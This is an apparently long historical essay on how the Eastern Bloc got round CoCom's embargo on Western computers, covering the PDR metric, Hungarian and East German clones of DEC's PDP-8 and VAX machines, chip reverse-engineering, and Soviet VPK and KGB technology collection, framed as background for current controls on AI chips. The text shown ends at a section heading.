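# How the Eastern Bloc got around CoCom's computer embargo, and what that says about controls on AI chips

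## What did CoCom forbid, and what were DEC's 32-bit computers?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union and its Eastern European partners, the Eastern Bloc, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris. The Bloc got such computers anyway. Its engineers copied Western designs, its intelligence services and their front companies bought or stole machines and documents, and some of its institutes sold genuine American computers under names of their own. The United States now restricts sales to China of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and people who doubt that those restrictions will hold often point to these three routes. This section starts with what the embargo covered, because a machine that a Hungarian buyer could have ordered with a licence is not evidence of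 evasion.

### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg began meeting on 1 January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by the end of 1953. *Stealing for the Soviet Union*, The Insider's history of Soviet sanctions evasion, puts the peak membership at seventeen. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed out to protect their neutrality, though Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

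CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous and were not legally binding. Each government wrote the agreed restrictions into its own law, issued its own export licences and prosecuted its own offenders. In Hong Kong, then under British rule, anyone who exported a listed article without a licence faced a fine of HK$500,000 and two years in prison under the *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1965). At first, American aid held the arrangement together. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid and did about $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the US had lost that leverage. The members stayed, with varying enthusiasm. "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter," a French spokesman told the Office of Technology Assessment.

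CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list, and an industrial list, which covered civilian goods with military uses, including computers. The industrial list had three grades, called Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without special permission, to sell List II goods only in fixed quantities, and to report sales of List III goods and monitor where they went. The embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, grew to 285 during the Korean War, fell to 118 by July 1958, and stood at 149 in 1976.

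A List I item could still go East legally if it received an exception. CoCom's members met weekly to consider requests and turned down very few, 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. American firms also filed about half of all requests, because the goods were so often computers, where the United States led. From 1973 to 1977, computers made up between half and two-thirds of the value that CoCom approved each year. The approval rate makes the system look somewhat more permissive than it was, since firms that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, and governments often settled awkward cases outside the committee. Governments could also invoke a "national interest exception" and export over the others' objections, but did so only about a dozen times in thirty years.

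The United States had its own list, longer than the common one, and claimed authority over American goods even after their first sale. A French firm reselling an American component therefore needed a licence from Washington. Acting alone could lose American firms sales to foreign competitors. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract went to a French company.

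CoCom's controls loosened in the 1970s. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and détente, the thaw between Washington and Moscow, made several members more relaxed about enforcement. Even then, a White House letter of December 1976, in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), describes an American policy that allowed the export of some finished computers to the Eastern Bloc but barred integrated-circuit equipment and computer manufacturing know-how.

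CoCom as a whole adopted that distinction in the 1980s, when its controls were stricter. In Hansard's *Computers strategic export controls* (1984), a British minister confirmed that the members had reached agreement in principle on 12 July 1984. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) reported that all members would now ban exports of the designs and blueprints for making computers, which only the United States had previously banned by statute. Getler's *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* (1984) reported that the deal also covered software for the first time. Many desktop computers could now be sold freely.

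### The machines from DEC

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American firm, made its name with minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or factory to own. The PDP-8 came out in 1965 and worked on 12 bits (0s or 1s) at a time. The 16-bit PDP-11 followed in 1970. DEC announced the VAX-11/780, the first of its 32-bit VAX family, in October 1977, according to Datapro's *DEC VAX-11 Systems* (1981). The Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer* dates its introduction to 1978 and lists a price of $120,000 to $160,000. By April 1981 customers had installed more than 2,000 VAXes.

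A 32-bit machine can add numbers in the billions in one step, where a 16-bit machine has to do the sum in pieces. The bigger gain was in how much memory a program could address. A 16-bit address can pick out only 65,536 bytes, roughly thirty pages of plain text, so programmers had to split anything larger and move the parts in and out of memory. A 32-bit address reaches about 4.3 billion bytes, and the VAX's operating system, VMS, let a program use that whole range by keeping on disk whatever did not fit in memory. Engineers who simulated circuits, calculated stresses in structures or laid out chips had problems this large, and until then they had mostly needed a far more expensive mainframe.

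DEC sold the VAX as a range of models. Datapro's *DEC VAX 11* for June 1983 rated the VAX-11/730 at a quarter of the speed of the 11/780, the 11/750 at about two-thirds, and the two-processor 11/782 at up to 1.8 times, but all four carried out the same 244 instructions. These instructions, together with the rules about memory and data that go with them, are the VAX architecture. The architecture is separate from any particular circuit, so a program written for one model ran on the others. The same program would also run on a clone, a machine made without DEC's involvement that followed the rules exactly.

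The 11/780 relied on microcode for much of the work of following the rules. A single VAX instruction can fetch two numbers from memory, add them, and store the result somewhere else. The 11/780's circuits did this as a series of much smaller steps, and the microcode, held in a special memory inside the processor, listed the steps for each instruction. Datapro's *DEC VAX 11 780*, from May 1978, mentions 12 kilobytes of writable storage for updating this microcode. For anyone copying the machine, microcode was one more thing to obtain or write, but it also meant that quite different circuits could carry out DEC's instructions.

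A chip is one piece of silicon, a board is a plate of wiring that carries many chips, and a system is the whole machine, with its boards, memory, disks, power supply and operating system. The 11/780's processor took up a set of boards, the MicroVAX I's took up two, and in the MicroVAX II of 1985 DEC fit the processor on a single chip. CoCom's entry for computers covered more than complete systems. The Hong Kong regulations put circuit boards and processor-and-memory combinations under the same item, so a seller could not escape the embargo by shipping the computer in parts.

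Eastern engineers cared so much about compatibility because it gave them access to software. A large operating system or circuit simulator takes many programmers years to write and more years to debug, but it can be copied onto a reel of magnetic tape. By the early 1980s, VAX users had a large stock of such programs. A country with a VAX-compatible machine could run all of them, already debugged by Western users, while a country with its own architecture had to write everything itself. The Bloc's joint effort to clone IBM's mainframes, which began in the late 1960s, offered the same advantage on a larger scale.

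### How CoCom measured a computer

To draw a line between harmless and dangerous computers, CoCom used a figure called the processing data rate, or PDR. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a report from the US standards institute, called it essentially a bit processing rate: it counts how many bits of instruction and data the processor gets through in a second. CoCom kept its list secret, but the published national lists were virtually identical to it, and the 1988 edition of the Hong Kong regulations prints the formula. For whole-number arithmetic it is:

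PDR = (0.85 × A + 0.15 × M + 0.55 × N) ÷ (0.85 × a + 0.15 × m)

Here A and M are the lengths in bits of an addition and a multiplication instruction, N is the length in bits of the numbers (counted as at least 16), and a and m are the times the two instructions take. If the times are in microseconds, the result is in millions of bits per second. A similar formula covers floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions, and the machine's PDR is the higher of the two results.

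The ceilings rose. Ahead of CoCom's 1974 list review, a directive signed by Henry Kissinger, which the CIA file reproduces, raised the US limit for eased approval from 8 to 32. Sales below that figure would be approved automatically 28 days after submission, provided the seller's staff visited the computer every month to check that it had not been moved or put to a different use. Larger machines needed individual review. The 1984 agreement raised the ceiling to 48. Pentagon officials called 48 a "red line" above which no mainframe could go East. In *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Commerce Department officials denied that CoCom had agreed to such a limit and called it an informal threshold that triggered closer scrutiny, but conceded that it existed in practice.

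A VAX-11/780's PDR comes out at about 65 or about 41, above or below 48, depending on how its instructions address memory. An addition instruction that contains a full memory address takes 56 bits on a VAX: 8 for the operation, 8 for a register (a storage slot inside the processor), 8 to mark the kind of address and 32 for the address itself. The Computer History Museum gives the machine's speed as one million instructions per second. Assuming, on that basis, one microsecond for both addition and multiplication, the top line of the formula is 0.85 × 56 + 0.15 × 56 + 0.55 × 16, or 64.8, and the bottom line is 1, so the PDR is about 65. But a VAX can also reach the same memory with a 32-bit instruction that adds a small offset to an address already in a register. Using 32 in place of 56 lowers the PDR to about 41.

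This is only an estimate, since the official calculation used the manufacturer's own times for the fastest suitable instructions. But the rules themselves were ambiguous. They told officials to include the bits "necessary to use the base register", the register holding the address, and Lawrence found several incompatible ways to read that phrase. The 11/782 is an easier case. Its two processors share a memory, and the rules added three-quarters of the second processor's rate to the first's, giving between 71 and 113. That fits The Wall Street Journal's remark that the 11/782 could stay on the banned list.

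PDR became a poorer measure as computers changed. In Lawrence's examples, based on the American limits for sales to China, sixteen linked processors, each rated at 88 and each with its own memory, would pass because officials rated every processor separately. Two of the same processors sharing one larger memory would fail, although they could do far less work. *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks et al., 1988) describes an April 1988 meeting at which a committee of specialists considered replacing the floating-point formula with test programs. The eventual successor was another calculated figure, composite theoretical performance. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the American threshold for a "supercomputer" on that scale from 195 to 1,500 million operations per second, and loosened other computer limits to match recent CoCom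 changes. CoCom's members dissolved it a few weeks later.

### Could a 32-bit computer go East?

For much of CoCom's life, word length did not determine whether a computer could be exported, though histories of Eastern Bloc computing often state that the rules kept 32-bit computers out. Hungary's Central Research Institute for Physics (KFKI) could not buy a PDP computer in the 1960s because of the embargo, so it cloned the PDP-8, a 12-bit machine (Szabo 2015, *Hungary's Early Years in the Ryad*). Two decades later, The Wall Street Journal thought some versions of the IBM 4300 series, a 32-bit family, were probably exportable under the 1984 agreement. The slower VAXes may have qualified too. Scaling the estimate above by Datapro's speed ratings gives the 11/730 a PDR of 10 to 16 and the 11/750 a PDR of 27 to 42, both under the limit of 48.

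Word length does appear in the 1988 list. Under the Hong Kong regulations, a complete computer fell outside the embargo only if it met every one of several conditions. Its PDR could not exceed 6.5 million bits per second, its memory could not exceed 6.2 million bits, and it could not contain a microprocessor (a processor on a chip) with a word length above 16 bits. The last condition kept the MicroVAX II and any personal computer built around Intel's 32-bit 386 chip from qualifying, however slowly they ran. The 11/780 had no microprocessor, but it exceeded the other two limits. Datapro listed its maximum memory as 2 million 32-bit words, or about 64 million bits, about ten times the limit.

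The same regulations also made an exception for computers built into other equipment. They allowed a PDR of up to 100 million bits per second if nobody could feasibly remove the computer or put it to another use. If it could be removed, the limit was 15 million.

An embargoed computer could still be exported if CoCom, in Paris, approved the request, and approval depended a good deal on the buyer's country. By October 1987 the United States would consider exports to communist China of machines rated at up to 155 million bits per second, more than twice the higher estimate for a VAX-11/780. The common statement is therefore too broad. The rules support a narrower claim, that by 1988 a computer built on a 32-bit chip needed the consent of every CoCom member before it could go to the Eastern Bloc. A buyer there had little prospect of getting one of the larger VAXes.

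## How did Eastern Bloc engineers copy Western computers?

An Eastern institute that couldn't get a licence for a VAX could still build a machine that ran DEC's software. How closely the machine had to resemble DEC's depended on what the engineers wanted to reuse. To run DEC's programs, they had to reproduce the architecture, which DEC described in its manuals. To run DEC's microcode as well, they had to reproduce the processor's internal design, down to the timing of each step. To make their own copies of DEC's processor chip, they had to reproduce its transistor layout and much of DEC's manufacturing process.

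### A PDP-8 from a free handbook

KFKI, the Budapest physics institute that could not buy a PDP-8, started on its own version in 1966. DEC gave away the *Small Computer Handbook*, which covered the PDP-8's instruction set and how to use it, according to *Lyukszalagtól az informatikáig* (Lukács, 2009), a talk by a former deputy director of KFKI's computing institute.

A PDP-8 instruction fills a single 12-bit word. Three of the bits give the operation, so there are only eight operations, and in the six that use memory the other nine bits give the address. Someone who knows these rules can work out what every register and memory cell should hold after any instruction, and can check a new machine against the answer. KFKI did not need DEC's circuit diagrams for this, because any circuit that gave the right results would do.

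So the engineers designed their own hardware. They surveyed the components they could get, designed the logic cards, learned to make printed circuit boards, and worked out the logic that joined the cards into a processor. Then they tested how much margin the circuits had before they failed, and wrote basic software, including an assembler, which translates a programmer's abbreviations into machine code. Lukács mentions germanium transistors, but *A TPA-évtizedek*, Varga's history of the institute's computers, mentions silicon ones from Japan. Programs would have run the same on either.

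KFKI showed the machine, the TPA-1001, at a symposium in the summer of 1968. It then built ten as a trial, to test whether it could get parts regularly and how users would take to the machine. The Central Committee had ruled that Hungary should meet its need for computers with Soviet products, so KFKI called its machine a "stored program analyser" (TPA in Hungarian) instead of a computer. In 1969 the developers joined DEC's user society and gained access to most of the existing PDP-8 software, according to *From The West To The East And Back Again* (2020), a history of Hungary's part in the Bloc's computer projects. Around 600 machines of this type were sold.

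Most of the institute's later computers also followed DEC's specifications but not its circuit designs. Varga counts 1,435 TPAs sold, of which 105 were card-for-card copies. Another 115 had original DEC processors, so they were closer to rebranded DEC machines than to clones. The entries in Lukács's tables add up to 1,623 machines, 83 of them marked as copied.

### The Ryad mainframes

In January 1968 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, invited the satellite countries to develop a family of compatible computers, which became known as Ryad. Later that year the project's Soviet leaders chose IBM's System/360 as the model. All the satellite countries that had joined, except East Germany, opposed the choice because they feared that copying would destroy their own computer industries and research. Hungary instead bought a licence for a small French computer that was not compatible with IBM's,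 and got a machine of that kind accepted as the smallest member of the family.

The Soviet leaders had good reasons for choosing IBM, and the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) puts the most weight on avoiding risk. IBM had already proved that one architecture could serve both small and large machines, and other Western firms had built successful computers with the same architecture. A great deal of software was also available for it.

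The Ryad engineers collected information on IBM's machines by virtually every means available. Some Soviet organisations had legally imported IBM computers, but the CIA judged that IBM's technical information, both public and confidential, had helped the engineers more than the machines had. This was largely because the Ryad machines used different parts. IBM built the 360 from hybrid circuits, in which separate tiny components sit together on a small carrier, while the Ryad machines used monolithic integrated circuits, with all the components on one piece of silicon. IBM's detailed wiring therefore solved some problems that the Ryad engineers did not have and did not address others that they faced.

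IBM's microcode was practically useless. Each step in a microcode program assumes that the circuits have finished the previous one. If an adder takes longer than the microcode allows, the next step picks up a wrong number. The CIA saw signs that Soviet engineers had tried IBM's microcode anyway in the ES-1020, one of the first models, and thought this might explain the failures of the early machines. Some of the first customers needed a software developer to rewrite the programs that transferred data to and from disks and tapes. The engineers eventually wrote new microcode for every model.

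Each country did its own engineering, so the results varied a good deal. An IBM 360 program failed when Hungarians tried to run it on an ES-1020, while East Germany's ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran applications on it without trouble. The ES-1040 still differed from IBM's machines, because it could queue up to six instructions while it fetched more, a combination that no single IBM model had.

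Working from documents could also mislead engineers. For the fast ES-1050, Soviet engineers used circuit boards with twelve layers of wiring, when American designers seldom used more than four for a similar number of chips. The CIA suggested that Western literature had praised multilayer boards at length, and that Soviet readers may have missed how American enthusiasm faded once factories found how many boards came out faulty. The ES-1050's chips also ran extremely hot. Some machines reportedly barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

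Western experts judged that the Bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, even though IBM had published a lot about them. Small differences in the hardware caused many small faults. Young programmers found the work dull, and nobody could learn from a manual how to test and assemble a large system. Soviet programmers kept IBM's commands in English, so operators at some installations needed dictionaries. The Soviets tried and failed to license IBM's software for the next generation of Ryad, which was modelled on the IBM 370.

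### A VAX built without a VAX

KFKI went further with the VAX-11/780. Its engineers aimed to build a machine that would run DEC's original microcode, an approach that had not worked for Ryad. According to Computer History Wiki's *TPA-11/580*, they started in 1983 without a VAX to examine, worked from whatever they could access, and finished in 1987.

DEC's microcode was attractive because it already carried out the instructions of both the 11/780 and the older PDP-11, and it handled the awkward cases, such as a number too large for its register or an instruction interrupted halfway through. Anyone who wrote a replacement would have had to match DEC's behaviour in all of these cases, or some program would eventually have gone wrong.

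Using the microcode put tight limits on the hardware, though. A microcode step is a long row of bits, and each group of bits controls one part of the processor. One group might select a register, another might make the arithmetic unit add or subtract, and another gives the location of the next step. The microcode works only if the same bits reach equivalent circuits and those circuits finish in time. KFKI therefore had to reproduce DEC's registers, the paths between them and the timing of the whole processor. The TPA-11/580 completed a step every 200 nanoseconds, as DEC's machine did.

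KFKI probably managed this because it could use the right kind of parts. DEC had built the 11/780 largely from standard logic chips, the kind several manufacturers sold, and the Hungarian processor also used fast logic chips, from Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments. The Ryad engineers, by contrast, had tried to run IBM's microcode on circuits with quite different speeds.

The Hungarian processor took up 26 boards, or 29 with options, while *DEC VAX 11 780* describes 29 slots in the DEC machine. Nobody could swap a board between the two. Varga nevertheless called the Hungarian processor a "bit-by-bit, module-by-module copy" in a mailing-list message that Garay (2000) quoted in *Re: VAX 11/780*. Both descriptions may be right, because a copy can follow DEC's microcode bit for bit and divide the work among boards as DEC did, but still have a different layout and different connectors on each board.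 Varga said that the connectors differed but that, as far as he knew, the electrical signals did not.

The finished TPA-11/580 ran VMS and DEC's own diagnostic programs. The diagnostics are better evidence of a faithful copy, because DEC wrote them to find faults in its own hardware, while an operating system may never use a faulty part of the processor. Lukács counts only 23 machines, including three later variants.

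### The K 1840 and the SM 1700

Robotron, East Germany's state computer maker, began work on the K 1840, its own copy of DEC's VAX-11/780, in August 1985 and had a prototype in April 1987. *Zusammenstellung der im VEB Kombinat Robotron produzierten Erzeugnisse der Rechentechnik* (Preußler and Weise, 2008), a product list by veterans of the firm, lists 220 K 1840s made from 1988 to 1990. It gives their speed as 1.1 million instructions per second, slightly above the one million usually quoted for DEC's machine. Robotron supplied the K 1840 with its own versions of the VMS and Unix operating systems, called SVP 1800 and MUTOS 1800. It also built 20 samples of a successor, the K 1845, modelled on DEC's VAX-11/785.

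The Soviet Union chose a much weaker VAX and made many more copies. The SM 1700 came from the Moscow institute INEUM and the Lithuanian firm Sigma, which produced about 3,000 from 1987 to 1990, according to Computer History Wiki's *CM 1700* (the Cyrillic letters for SM look like CM). Its processor had a 270-nanosecond cycle, and in a speed test it matched the VAX-11/730, the slowest of DEC's early models. One user remembered its small hard disks as very unreliable. That is only one person's memory, but Ryad's users had similar complaints about Eastern disks. Telbisz, a KFKI colleague of Lukács who spoke at the same event, said that Bulgarian disks for the institute's Ryad mainframe failed so often that programmers had to write their own error-correction routine to make the system usable.

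The low speed mattered less than it might seem, since programs for the larger VAXes still ran on the SM 1700, only more slowly.

### Changing software without its source code

None of the copies was perfect, so DEC's software needed changes. The differences were greatest around the processor, where institutes attached whatever disks, displays and network equipment they had. According to Lukács, the programmers had to keep users of standard DEC operating systems and programs from noticing the hardware differences.

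Programmers write software as source code, with names and comments that explain what each part does. Another program translates it into binary, the numeric instructions that the machine carries out. KFKI had DEC's software only in binary, so its engineers had to work out from those instructions how the software worked before making their changes.

A program can translate another program's machine code back into readable instructions. On a VAX, for example, the three bytes D0, 50 and 51 (in base 16) mean "copy register 0 into register 1". But VAX instructions vary in length from 1 byte to 54, so a translator that starts one byte too late can produce nonsense, and DEC's programs mixed data in with the instructions. Even with a correct translation, a programmer still has to work out what each routine does, such as controlling a disk drive, from what it reads and writes.

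The change could be small. If an institute's disk controller expected a command in a different form, a programmer had to find the instructions that sent the command and replace them. If the new instructions did not fit in the old space, the programmer put them elsewhere in memory and added a jump there and another back. In a mailing-list message, Varga (1998) described a surviving TPA-11/582, the institute's copy of the two-processor VAX-11/782, that ran "a somewhat hacked version" of VMS. Programmers presumably had to find many of the same places again in each new version of VMS.

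### The metric inch

American manufacturers spaced the pins of their chips a tenth of an inch (2.54 millimetres) apart. Eastern Bloc standards rounded this to 2.5 millimetres, which engineers nicknamed the metric inch. The difference of 0.04 millimetres adds up along a row. A small chip with seven pins on each side has six gaps, so its last pin is 0.24 millimetres out of place, and a technician can bend the legs to fit. On a chip with twenty pins on each side, the last pin is 0.76 millimetres out, almost a third of the distance to the next hole. Long connectors are worse because they can't be bent to fit.

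An Eastern computer that ran DEC's programs did not necessarily accept DEC's boards. In the mailing-list thread *I just love this translation*, a collector with an Elektronika 60, a Soviet machine similar to DEC's small PDP-11/03, says he does not regard it as a true clone because its connectors look like DEC's but have metric spacing, its boards are larger, and most of its chips and circuits are different.

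Engineers could get around this when the electrical signals matched. Owners of Hungarian TPAs used cables with a DEC connector at one end and a Hungarian one at the other, and Varga reported that original DEC network cards worked in the machines. But owners could not replace a broken processor board with a Western spare.

### Copying the MicroVAX chip

The MicroVAX II of 1985 made this kind of copying much harder. Engineers could imitate the 11/780 by buying similar logic chips and wiring them together, but in the MicroVAX II the equivalent wiring was inside a single chip, the MicroVAX 78032, which DEC made itself. In 1986 East German engineers set out to copy that chip. VEB Mikroelektronik in Erfurt called its version the U80701, and Robotron designed the K 1820 computer around it.

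To copy a chip, engineers have to recover its design from a stack of very thin layers. In DEC's 78032, the bottom layer is silicon, with some areas treated to conduct electricity. Above it are narrow strips of a material called polysilicon, and above those are two layers of metal wiring, with insulating glass in between. Each place where a polysilicon strip crosses a conducting area is a transistor, and the voltage on the strip switches the current underneath on or off.

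Engineers usually begin by opening the chip's package. They take off the lid if the package is ceramic, or dissolve the package with acid if it is plastic. They photograph the bare chip through a microscope in many overlapping frames and join these into one large picture. Then they remove the top layer with a chemical that leaves the layers below mostly intact, photograph the layer underneath, and repeat until they reach the silicon. This destroys the chip, so a copying team needs a supply of samples, which intelligence services and front companies often provided.

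Next, the engineers line up the pictures and trace them. They draw a transistor wherever polysilicon crosses conducting silicon and a connection for each metal line, until they have a complete circuit diagram. DEC's chip had room for roughly 125,000 transistors, so tracing errors were inevitable. Teams look for them by simulating the circuit and comparing it with a real chip.

The job was smaller than that number suggests because parts of the chip repeat. Digital Technical Journal's *MicroVAX II System* (1986), a set of articles by DEC engineers, gives the size of the chip's microcode memory as 62 kilobits. If each bit took up one transistor position, this memory accounted for about half the total, and it consisted of one small cell repeated many times. This type of permanent memory stores its bits in its physical pattern, so engineers who learned to read one cell could recover DEC's microcode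 from the photographs and reproduce it without understanding it.

Engineers had to copy more than the processor to build a fast computer. To save space, DEC's designers put only 175 of the VAX's 304 instructions into the processor chip's microcode. A separate floating-point chip handled another 70, and software handled the remaining 59. The East German chipset had five chips, including a floating-point chip and those that connected the processor to the rest of the computer.

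After tracing the chip, the team redraws each layer as a mask, a stencil through which light prints the pattern onto silicon. The drawing has to suit the factory that will make the copy. The smallest features in DEC's process were 3 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. A factory that could print only wider lines would have had to enlarge the design, and the larger chip would have been slower and more likely to contain a defect.

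Printing the right shapes does not guarantee a working chip either. A transistor's strength also depends on the thickness of the insulation under its polysilicon strip and on how the silicon was treated, and a photograph shows neither. In chips of this generation, one transistor in a typical logic circuit always pulled the output up towards a 1, and others switched on to pull it down to a 0. If a copier's factory made the pull-up transistor a little too strong, the output would not drop far enough, and the next circuit could read a 0 as a 1, even if the layout had been copied exactly.

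Soviet factories had run into a similar problem with far simpler chips. For the Ryad machines they tried to reproduce Texas Instruments' 7400 series, a family of basic logic chips. The CIA found that the first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later versions had an extra transistor. One transistor in the original circuit was slow to switch off once fully on, and American factories fixed this by adding gold to a precise spot on the silicon. The Soviet chips used the extra transistor to reach the same speed. The CIA thought that Soviet factories might have been unable to place the gold so precisely, or that the designers might have adapted an older Western circuit. Either way, it judged the Soviet process to be similar to American practice five to seven years earlier.

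DEC itself worried about the factory as much as about the design. A manager wrote in the Digital Technical Journal that the company had risked having to test a new process, production line, chip design, package and computer all at once, with no way of telling which was at fault if something failed. That could have delayed the project by months or even years. DEC therefore turned the smaller of its two production lines into a pilot line and ran a test design on it before the real chip arrived. DEC then had to fix fewer than 20 bugs before the computer could start its operating system.

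Engineers copying a chip can test their work by plugging a genuine chip into their own board or tester, and their own chip into a genuine computer. They also know that the design works. But their factory still has to meet the required manufacturing standard, and photographs of the chip can't show them how to do that.

Erfurt partly succeeded. A photograph on Chess Programming Wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt* shows East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, accepting a U80701 at the party's headquarters on 14 August 1989. The K 1820 reached about 90 per cent of the K 1840's speed. Robotron had built only about ten samples by the middle of 1990, when currency union with West Germany put its products in competition with Western ones and work stopped. The small number therefore doesn't show that the chip failed, but it leaves open whether Erfurt could have made it in quantity at a reasonable cost.

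### How long each copy took

The delays below run from the year the Western original appeared to the year the copy was finished or went into production. For the K 1820, the delay runs to the year of the samples.

| Western original | Eastern copy | Delay in years | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-8 (1965) | TPA-1001, Hungary (1968) | 3 | about 600, with later versions |
| IBM 360 (1964) | ES-1040, East Germany (1973) | 9 | 380 |
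| IBM 370 (1970) | ES-1055, East Germany (1980) | 10 | 250, plus 660 of an improved model |
| VAX-11/780 (1977) | TPA-11/580, Hungary (1987) | 10 | 23, with variants |
| VAX-11/780 (1977) | K 1840, East Germany (1988) | 11 | 220 |
| VAX-11/730 (1982) | SM 1700, Soviet Union (1987) | 5 | about 3,000 |
| MicroVAX II (1985) | K 1820, East Germany (1990) | 5 | 10 samples |

Most of the delay in copying the VAX-11/780 came before engineers in Hungary and East Germany started work. KFKI started six years after DEC announced the machine and took four years, while Robotron started eight years after and took about three. Engineers started copying the PDP-8 and the MicroVAX II within about a year, and took two and four years respectively. Copying took two to four years whether the team worked from a handbook or a chip, so the delay depended more on when engineers chose to start and whether they had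 the parts and samples to do so.

That was no faster than DEC, which formally started on the MicroVAX chip in July 1982 and sold computers with it in 1985. Copying reduced the risk of a design that did not work or had no software, but it seems to have saved little time.

The SM 1700's five-year delay also understates the Soviet lag. The VAX-11/730 was a late, cheap version of an architecture that DEC had announced in 1977, so Soviet users waited ten years for a domestic machine that could run VAX programs.

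## How did intelligence services and front companies obtain what could not be bought?

To make copies of Western chips, Eastern engineers needed genuine ones to photograph and manufacturing equipment that Western governments did not want them to have. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) is the fullest public account of how the Soviet Union got both, and it describes two programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian name) sent collectors to obtain single samples and documents for Soviet designers to study. In the other, the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk and put it straight into factories.

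The Pentagon wrote the paper to win support for tighter export controls. It did not identify its sources, except to say that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Much of it probably came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996), photographed 4,000 documents on the collection effort and gave them to French intelligence. The counts of requests and samples seem to come from records that Soviet officials kept for their own use, so they are probably fairly sound, although the collectors had an interest in reporting success. The estimates of money saved are less reliable, because Soviet managers tended to inflate them to enhance their own role, as the Pentagon itself noted.

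### The VPK's shopping list

The VPK brought together the ministers who ran the main Soviet defence industries. Design bureaus in twelve industries told it what they wanted from the West, and it turned their requests into a list of "requirements". Each entry described the item and listed the ministry that wanted it, the agencies that should try to obtain it and the most a collector could spend. Many also named the Western firm that had the item, and some named a person.

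The main collectors were the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. The KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad under cover as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected scientific information as part of the job. The trade ministry, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees also had collection targets and worked mostly through open contacts such as conferences, exchanges and ordinary purchases.

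In the early 1980s, a request for a memory tester from Xincom, a business of the American firm Fairchild, went through the whole system. A memory tester writes patterns of 0s and 1s into a memory chip and reads them back at different speeds and voltages to find the cells that fail. Chip factories need these testers to separate good chips from bad, and a team copying a Western chip can use one to study it.

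The Soviet electronics ministry asked for a sample of the tester and its documents. The VPK approved the request, set a spending limit and gave the job to the trade ministry and the KGB, and the collectors got a tester. Soviet engineers used its design ideas in a tester of their own, which by the Pentagon's account saved several hundred person-years of work. The ministries evaluated what they received, and every year the VPK combined their evaluations into a report for the head of the Soviet government and the Communist Party's Central Committee. The report gave the number of documents and samples received, requirements met and rubles saved.

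The ministry had also wanted to buy testers in volume for its production lines, so the two programmes overlapped, and the same officers sometimes worked for both.

### What the collectors brought back

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, which the Pentagon put at roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Collectors met about a third of the requirements each year, wholly or in part. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a history of Vetrov's leak, reports that the KGB's technology officers met between 66 and 75 per cent of theirs. The two rates may be compatible, because unmet requirements stayed on the list. If collectors had a one-in-three chance of meeting a requirement each year, they would have met about 70 per cent of them after three years.

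From 1976 to 1980 the collectors brought in more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and more than 400,000 documents. Soviet military projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents. American officials, including CIA director William Casey in the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), repeated these totals in speeches and testimony for years. Their statements probably all rely on the same captured records, so they don't independently confirm the totals.

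The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents acquired each year were unclassified, and that companies or governments restricted only 10 to 20 per cent of those. By that estimate, between 72,000 and 81,000 documents a year were open to anyone who asked. They included studies by the American space agency NASA and reports that the US Commerce Department sold to the public. The VPK also identified at least 35 scientific conferences as sources of specific data.

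Espionage mattered for a much smaller group of items. Soviet officials judged only 5 to 10 per cent of the 3,500 requirements fully met in 1976–80, or 175 to 350, to be the most significant for military research. The intelligence services and their East European partners met about 90 per cent of these.

Western companies saw the East European services as less of a threat than the Soviet ones, and East European officers could travel more freely in several countries, including the United States. Poland's service recruited William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft who was in debt and behind on his taxes. His recruiter was a neighbour and tennis partner who managed a Polish-owned machinery company. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) reports that Bell photographed more than twenty classified reports and received $110,000 over three years. Polish officers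 knew the identification numbers of the documents they wanted from him.

The VPK had less interest in DEC. The Office of the Secretary of Defense ranked large American defence contractors by how often Soviet requests named them, and General Electric came first, IBM nineteenth and DEC twenty-ninth. Because many firms tied, the ranking ended at thirty-second place, so DEC was near the bottom. But a collector could get a VAX without a spy inside DEC, because DEC sold them to thousands of customers, any of whom could pass one on.

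### Buying equipment for whole factories

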